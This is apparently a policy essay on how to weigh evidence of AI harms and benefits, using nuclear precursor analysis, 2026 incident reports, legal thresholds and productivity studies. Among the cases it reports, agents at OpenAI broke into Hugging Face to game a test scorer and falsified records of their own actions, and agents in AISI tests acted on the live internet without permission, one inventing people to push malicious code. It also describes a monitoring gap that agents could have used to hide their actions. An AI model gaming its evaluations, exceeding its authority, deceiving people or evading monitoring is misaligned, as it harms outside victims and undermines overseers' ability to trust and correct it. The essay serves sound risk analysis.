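Some of these hard-to-see failures became known in the summer of 2026. AI agents under test at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outsiders without permission. Nobody died, and the known damage was far smaller than anything legislators call a catastrophe.

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. In a laboratory demonstration, by contrast, researchers create the danger on purpose and control what it can reach. A forecast may be a good reason to prepare, but it is not an observation, because the event has not happened yet. For example, IBTimes UK reports that Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.

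One event can be both a harm and a near miss. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed the company, and it was a near miss for any worse harm the agents could have done with the same access. People who argue over whether AI harm has been observed therefore need to say which harm they mean.

### How nuclear regulators count near misses

Reactor accidents that damage the core are too rare for regulators to learn much by counting them, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies precursors, events that would have damaged a core if other things had gone wrong too. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts use a risk model of the plant to estimate the chance that each event would have ended in core damage. An event usually counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least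 one in 1,000.

Adding up the chances gives the expected number of accidents from those events. Five events at 1 per cent each give 0.05 expected accidents, or one accident on average if the same five events happened 20 times. The sum is too low if people fail to report some events. If the five were only a fifth of the total, and the rest were equally dangerous, the expected number would be 0.25. The sum also covers only past events, so it overstates future risk if operators have since fixed the faults.

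Near misses need to be weighed as well as counted, because a few can account for most of the risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at American nuclear plants in the ten years to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the other 72.

Safety specialists have long disagreed about how much small accidents reveal about large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many managers took this "accident pyramid" to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Critics reply that the ratio varies between workplaces and that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an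 explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, where the record on everyday injuries had been improving. The number of AI incidents is similarly a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because an agent that downloads a file without permission may have little in common with one that could disable a power grid.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could attack software. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported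 that they gained administrator-level control of part of the company's systems and copied four private collections of code.

The agents were apparently trying to pass their test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. This behaviour makes it more credible that a capable system might hide its failures, though these agents were trying to deceive a scoring program rather than the people investigating them.

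Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on error-prone AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

OpenAI had its own near misses before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act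 on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

The NRC would have required a nuclear operator to report many events of comparable concern, and its analysts would have judged them independently. OpenAI was running the test, and its own employees judged the alarm in June.

### The British tests

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI found that agents it was testing had also targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

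Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are unreliable as failure rates, because some agents found and used instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

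AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted, but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. Precursor analysis would express that judgement as a probability. Suppose that one malicious change in 20 gets past a maintainer, that one in five of those reaches many users before anyone notices, and that one in ten of those causes catastrophic damage. Each attempt would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, which is the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor to core damage. Researchers could measure the first probability by sending disguised flaws to maintainers who had agreed to take part. The third would be largely guesswork, because nobody has models of how damage from AI spreads that are equivalent to the NRC's plant models.

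### Whether sceptics have raised the standard

Advocates of precaution can argue that sceptics have now received the warnings they asked for and have responded by asking for more. This is a serious charge, because nobody can satisfy a standard that rises whenever someone meets it. To support the charge, advocates have to show that a particular sceptic named a condition beforehand, that the condition has been met, and that the same sceptic now wants something else.

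| Who | What they asked for | What the incidents of 2026 provided |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | A real case of someone misusing a foundation model to cause mass casualties | No such case |
| Basharzad | Clear evidence of widespread economic harm | No such evidence |
| Casado | Evidence of a new class of risk | Arguable: agents chose their own targets, but used many familiar hacking methods |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Strong evidence, which could include a dangerous capability | Strong evidence that agents can break into real systems, but none about weapons |

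NetChoice and Basharzad have not moved their standards, because the incidents were not the kind of harm they had asked to see. One can still object, using the single-event argument, that NetChoice's standard was bad from the start for the worst disasters. It is hard to tell whether Casado or Bommasani and colleagues have moved their standards, because their conditions were too vague.

The NRC avoided this problem by publishing its standard in advance. NRC (1999) gives the agency's goal as no more than one significant precursor a year, so a second in the same year would have meant that the agency had missed its goal.

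Advocates of precaution also have to say what evidence would have lowered their estimate of the danger. Suppose one of them thought it 20 per cent likely that current agents were dangerously hard to control. She put the probability of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face at 90 per cent if they were and 30 per cent if they were not, since careless testing might be enough to cause one. The break-in should raise her estimate from 20 to about 43 per cent. But if the summer had passed without a break-in, and she could be sure of hearing about one, her estimate should have fallen to about 3 per cent. Someone whose estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent in that case has no grounds for raising it after a break-in.

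Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, did publicly change her mind. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She calls the attack a major warning shot and fears there may not be another as clear, because future agents could hide their tracks better. She says the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier.

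"More than halfway" conveys an impression of distance rather than a probability, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. Agents that cheat on tests would have to start seeking control of the company, and then keep it when people tried to take it back. Her forecast is easier to check. At the end of August she expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. If careful tests in March 2027 show that the best agents cannot do this, she should worry less.

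### Poor configuration and weak security

Two writers who describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress published a sceptical account of the attack in the Breakthrough Journal. They argue that the agents had learned to cheat because OpenAI's training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured test environment and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

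OpenAI gives them some support. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure, and found that the model could be more than 100 times less likely to do so when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI was testing its own product, however. And if customers ran 1,000 times as many sessions as the company's testers, each with the same incentive to compromise infrastructure, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten times as many attempts as in testing.

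Poor configuration explains less of what happened at AISI. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its task. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and misbehaved anyway. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and said that doing so and switching off developers' filters were common practice in such tests.

The Breakthrough writers' condition that a model be commercially released also leaves out many of the people at risk. Agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, whose users could not have protected themselves by avoiding OpenAI's products. The writers compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find its faults. The comparison is fair, but governments regulate test flights too, because a prototype can crash and harm people on the ground.

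Even if the sceptics are right about the causes, that does not show that rules are unnecessary. Poor configuration and weak security are ordinary causes of industrial accidents, and safety rules often address them. Someone who blames OpenAI's test environment has a reason to support security standards for test environments. The same diagnosis is a good argument against halting AI development, because a halt would be a disproportionate response to bad network settings.

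In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), Michael Lind gives a different reason for not writing new AI rules. He argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI, and that governments should regulate its uses in fields such as medicine and commerce. He cites Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden. Trump did say that the existing justice system could find wrongdoing "very easily". But in the post Lind quotes, Khan argued that AI companies are not exempt from current law, and that any new efforts should happen "alongside" its enforcement. A November column in Townhall reports that she later called the current framework well suited to AI.

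Lind's argument is strong for harms with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, and the prospect of paying damages gives every developer a reason to be careful. But the software maintainer who rejected the agent's code lost little he could sue over, however much damage the code might have done. American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in knowingly, and knowledge is hard to prove against a company that didn't expect what its agents did. Rules for medicine or commerce would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had not put it to use in any such field. Existing law is therefore weakest on near misses, unless Lind's "modifications" include a duty to report them.

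### What the law counts as a catastrophe

The 2026 incidents were well below the casualty and damage figures that legislators have used to define catastrophic harm from AI.

| Law or bill | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number given | $500 million, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Defining harms that developers must guard against |
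| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Defining risks that developers must plan for, and one kind of incident they must report |
| RAISE Act, New York (as the legislature first passed it in 2025) | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Defining harms that developers must guard against |
| AI Act, European Union | One death, or serious harm to a person's health | No figure | Defining incidents that developers must report |

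Most of these thresholds define what developers should try to prevent. California requires a safety plan whether or not 50 people have already died. A sceptic can point out that the Hugging Face attack cost far less than $1 billion and so was not a catastrophe, but this does not show that a law against catastrophes came too early. The reporting duties, by contrast, mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

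An attack also does not need far-fetched capabilities to cause $1 billion in damage. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* lists the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover among recent British victims of cyberattacks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the country's economy about £1.9 billion. Agents with the skills to break into Hugging Face might therefore cause damage above California's threshold if they disabled a company like Jaguar Land Rover, though they are much less likely to be able to kill 50 people.

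### Three Mile Island

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks it may take a serious crisis to teach AI companies how dangerous their technology is. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he compared a possible AI-enabled attack on financial systems or power generation to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

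The comparison fits near misses better than catastrophes. Nobody died as a direct result of the meltdown at Three Mile Island, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the accident changed how Americans regulated reactors. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a review group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors, and the agency set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident.

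A near miss preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the core survived. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, because nobody had passed on the lesson in a form they could use. If Hinton is right that companies will learn only from a crisis, the events at Hugging Face may also turn out to be a warning that fails to prevent a worse accident.

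### The attack on Britain's pensions ministry

The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions comes closer to what the public would recognise as harm. Some benefit and pension services were offline for more than 48 hours, and the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data. Part of the disruption occurred because officials took the services down themselves to prevent something worse.

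AI's role in the attack is less certain than the disruption. Burnham inferred it from the speed and nature of the activity, and the government has not named the attackers or their tools. IBTimes UK warns against treating his assessment as a completed forensic finding. Skilled people with ordinary automated tools can also work quickly, so speed alone is only moderate evidence of AI use. Mint reported that Burnham told MPs AI had reached a "tipping point" beyond which it could cause significant harm, and that Anthropic delayed its next model the following week to improve its safety and security.

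The attack does not meet NetChoice's standard, since nobody died, or Basharzad's, since the economic damage was not widespread. For anyone who would accept actual cyber harm as grounds for new rules, whether the attack qualifies depends on what the investigators find about AI's part in it. Even a clear finding would mainly be evidence about people who use AI as a weapon, and would add little to what Hugging Face and AISI revealed about agents that choose a target nobody gave them.

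## Evidence for benefits held to the same standard

Sceptics reasonably ask how much AI contributed to the attack on Britain's pensions ministry, and the same question applies to AI's benefits. When a programmer finishes a project early or a biologist identifies an enzyme, it is often unclear how much AI helped, and even less clear whether a proposed rule would have got in the way. Advocates of precaution argue that opponents of regulation accept weaker evidence for benefits than they demand for harms.

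### The argument for equal standards

The argument has three premises:

1. Most of the cost of an AI rule consists of forgone benefits, the goods that the rule delays or prevents.
2. Nobody can observe those benefits when deciding on the rule, because they depend on what developers would otherwise have built and how people would have used it. They are forecasts.
3. Someone who gives a forecast harm less weight because the evidence for it is weak must do the same to a forecast benefit whose evidence is equally weak.

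If the premises are true, a critic cannot dismiss a catastrophe as speculative and then give full weight to speculative cures that might be lost by preventing it.

The earlier example was a rule that costs $10 billion and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose $1 billion of that cost is compliance work and the other $9 billion is forgone benefits. A critic who distrusts weak evidence might count only a tenth of any forecast loss or gain.

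| What the critic discounts | Cost of the rule | What it would save if catastrophe were certain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | 1% |
| Only the harm | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| The harm and the forgone benefits | $1.9 billion | $100 billion | 1.9% |

Discounting only the harm makes the break-even probability ten times as high, while discounting both the harm and the benefits makes it less than twice as high. It still rises because compliance costs are fairly certain, so they are not discounted. The argument is therefore weak when most of a rule's cost is staff time. If the whole $10 billion went on compliance, even a critic who discounted both would need a 10 per cent risk of harm to justify the rule.

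Critics who ask for evidence of marginal risk should also count only marginal benefits, and they should weigh against a rule only the marginal benefits it would take away. A duty to report incidents, for example, would not take away every benefit AI might bring.

Under the third premise, a critic can treat benefits more generously than harms if the evidence for benefits is better. Whether it is better depends on what researchers have measured.

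### Three questions for any claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest that policymakers ask exactly what is being claimed, what was measured, and whether the measurement supports the claim. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65 per cent correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence that it can reason like a scientist in general, because the questions do not cover that.

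Salaudeen and colleagues focus on claims about what AI can do, but say the same test works for claims about risk. They warn that governments relying on bad measurements might trust unsafe systems or needlessly restrict safe ones.

### A trial with laboratory novices

People who fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons often cite models' high scores on biology tests. Those scores measure a model's answers, not what a novice could do with them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without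 the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have cut a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The AI group did get further, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

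So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Someone who thought AI either doubled the odds or had no effect, and considered the two equally likely, should lower her estimate of a doubling only to about 40 per cent on learning that the result was not statistically significant. The AI group's slightly worse result should lower it somewhat more. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

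The trial is also evidence about benefits, because growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary skills for a biology student. Anyone who concludes from it that chatbots do not help novices make viruses should also doubt that they help novices learn laboratory work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group. An enthusiast might cite this as evidence of a benefit, but biosecurity experts worry about the same kind of help.

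### Writing more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so its benefits should be easier to measure in software than elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. On the company's own measure, which counts only approved requests and includes engineers who produced none, the increase was 2.31-fold.

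AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI with coworkers whose use did not change in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

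The extra requests were larger than before and developers did not have to undo a greater share of them, so they were not padding. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the added code. They also chose a company with unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

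Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by up to 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by 50 per cent and releases of finished software by 30 per cent. Comparing 180 with 30 is slightly misleading because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer and colleagues did not estimate how the most autonomous tools affect releases. Without those tools, saved changes rose by 140 per cent, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a product for launch.

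They also found that developers were adding more apps to major app stores, but that total use of new apps in the first three months had not risen. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

Company finances offer a broader measure. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, 80 per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The latter figure was about the same a year earlier, at 39 per cent (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Profit doesn't capture every benefit, since competition may lead companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices or better products.

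A 30 per cent increase in software releases would still be impressive for most technologies. But someone who cites the 180 per cent figure as AI's benefit is mistaking something easy to measure for the outcome people care about, as is someone who treats a biology quiz as proof that a chatbot can help build a weapon.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Much of the hope for AI concerns medicine, where the evidence is more preliminary. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had searched genetic databases for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted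 by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was preliminary but might have uses in gene therapy. He also predicted "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his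 work.

Salaudeen and colleagues' questions help to separate three claims that the announcement combined. There is good evidence that Claude's agents can search a vast database and pick out a pattern worth studying. It is unresolved whether they did so without help from Mestre's research. Nobody has shown that the CRISPR-like system can edit genes, let alone treat a disease. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart calls the results interesting but preliminary.

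If Mestre's team had already found the pattern, as he claims, the marginal benefit of Claude's agents was a faster search rather than a discovery science would otherwise have lacked. But Mestre also gave evidence of AI's usefulness when he told reporters that Claude had completely changed the way he worked.

Amodei is a poor example of a double standard, because he had recently called for slower AI development, citing its risks. A person applies a double standard if they count a possible gene therapy as a reason against a safety rule but refuse to count a possible engineered virus as a reason for it.

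### What people's choices show

Defenders of AI's benefits can point to what people do. He and colleagues report that the software company's monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and companies rarely accept a twentyfold increase in the bill for a tool they find useless. In a new productivity study, METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusal made the results unreliable, since the people who benefited most were probably missing, but it is also evidence that those who refused valued the tools.

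People can still misjudge the value of what they are paying for. In METR's 2025 trial, as the blogger Dubach recounts, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR believes that developers gain more from the newer tools, so the trial shows that people can misjudge their own productivity but is not a reliable measure of AI's effect on it today. The software company's spending may also reflect pressure to reach its target. In McKinsey's survey, most organisations planned to spend more on AI though only a minority had seen any effect on profit, so some of that planned spending must rest on expected future benefits.

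A second defence is that people have already seen AI's benefits, while they only infer that it could cause a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to trust claims about present benefits more than claims about extinction. But the benefits lost to a rule on future frontier models would mostly be ones nobody has seen yet, such as cures a stronger model might find. Those benefits are also inferred, and people have already observed some harms, such as the agent break-ins of 2026. A critic who relies only on observation has to compare the value of existing tools with harms like those break-ins, leaving out both future cures and catastrophes.

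### Liberty and harm to outsiders

One can accept all this and still ask more of regulators than of companies, on the liberal principle that coercion needs a good reason. Customers can refuse a product that a company offers, but a government ban takes away that choice. On this view, regulators bear a heavier burden of proof, even if their evidence is equally good, because only they propose to use force. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such a presumption when they place the burden on those who would restrict AI development.

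This is a moral reason for unequal treatment, but it does not tell regulators how strong the presumption should be. One way to express its strength is to require that a rule's expected savings be at least *k* times its cost, so that the break-even probability becomes

*p\** = *kC* / (*eL*).

If *k* is 3, the $10 billion rule is justified at a 3 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent. Waiting until catastrophe was certain would be justified only if *k* were 100. Anyone who holds that view would need a reason to think that a dollar lost to regulation matters as much as a hundred dollars lost to a disaster. The presumption should also be weaker for a reporting duty than for a ban, since a developer that has to report can still build and sell its model.

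The presumption is strongest when the people who choose a product also bear its risks. But neither Hugging Face nor RubyGems agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Economists call costs like theirs externalities because they fall on people outside the transaction. A customer's willingness to pay for a model does not measure how much those people would pay to avoid the damage. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the liberal view, accepted that the state may restrain people to prevent harm to others.

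Making companies pay for the damage would restrict them less than a ban, but it cannot cover the largest losses. A company worth $100 billion could pay at most 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, so the risk of bankruptcy would not make it consider the other 99 per cent.

Externalities can also be good. Patients may benefit from a discovery made with AI even if they never paid for a model, so willingness to pay can understate benefits as well as ignore harms. Almost every activity also puts strangers at some small risk. Drivers don't have to prove that they will never hit anyone, but they do need a licence. The liberty argument is therefore a good argument against making developers prove the absence of risk, but not against asking them to take precautions when outsiders could be badly hurt.

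### Whether alarming results get too little scrutiny

Sceptics also allege the opposite double standard. They argue that frightening test results spread quickly, while few people notice when the danger fails to appear. Casado made this complaint about GPT-2. Developers may even gain from alarm. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) criticises the industry's influence on research, but she reports a cynical view that AI companies overstate the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them.

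The novice trial gives this complaint some support. Before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were much too high, so part of the mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is. The predicted success rate for the AI group was 2.25 times that for the internet group, which is within the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast effect of AI.

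Forecasts of job losses have also exceeded the losses reported so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had. The cuts may come later, but people who cite such expectations as evidence of harm should say how accurate the previous year's expectations were.

There is also evidence that researchers and policymakers focus more on AI's benefits than on its risks. Casper and colleagues cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which overwhelmingly stressed technical performance. Hiscott says that only 2 per cent of them mentioned any negative potential. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how researchers treat risk today. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that reports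 by AI committees in 18 American states emphasised benefits more than risks, which they often treated only briefly. That emphasis could be justified if the benefits are larger or better established, but a committee cannot easily judge that after examining the risks only briefly.

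## Claims of safety and who must prove them

A committee that examines AI's risks only briefly will probably rely on what developers say about their own models. In 2026, developers made three kinds of safety claim, which need different evidence. The first is that there is no evidence of danger, as when a householder smells no gas. The second is that there is evidence of no danger, as when his working gas detector reads zero. The third is that the danger is below a stated level, as when the detector finds gas at a tenth of the concentration that could explode.

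### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on how the company tested the model, says that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way around the model's safeguards. The value of this claim depends on how hard people looked. On weapons, Anthropic goes further and offers some evidence that the model is not dangerous. It judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, because the model still has several weaknesses that ruled this out for an earlier one.

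Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This rating places the danger below a stated level, but the card's summary gives no figure for "low". A reader cannot tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and a rule worth having at the first probability may be wasteful at the second.

The rating had recently got worse. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for another model, Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had changed this to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 then achieved the best score so far on the company's main alignment test, but the rating stayed at "low". The rating evidently reflects Anthropic's trust in its tests as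 well as its models' performance on them. That is reasonable, since a good score means less once the tester knows the tests miss things.

In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not make a safety claim about its forthcoming model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

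OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have left Astra under weaker controls for that long. But almost anyone can say they cannot rule something out, so the phrase justifies action only when evidence supports it. OpenAI had strong test results and expert opinions.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a harm from arguments that safeguards will prevent it. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so it argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets no limit on how likely such harm may be. OpenAI released the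 model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

### Why outsiders struggle to check these claims

Developers usually choose the tests, run them and decide whether the results are good enough. They have a financial interest in the outcome, though they sometimes publish results that count against them. In September, for example, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

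Some of OpenAI's evidence about the original Astra is good. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Because the older model failed so often, Astra's clean result is evidence of no danger, at least under those conditions. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 100 clean tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

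Astra's refusal rate alone is also little evidence of safety against persistent attackers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals about 59 per cent of the time. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, including automatic classifiers and restrictions on risky accounts.

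Outside reviewers can find problems that developers miss. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

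Tests can also fail to measure what a model is able to do. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Even if the model had not seen any of it, a perfect score would show only that the model's ability is at least as great as the test can measure. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work have reached this point and that the company now relies on judgement.

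Test results also depend on how they are scored. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

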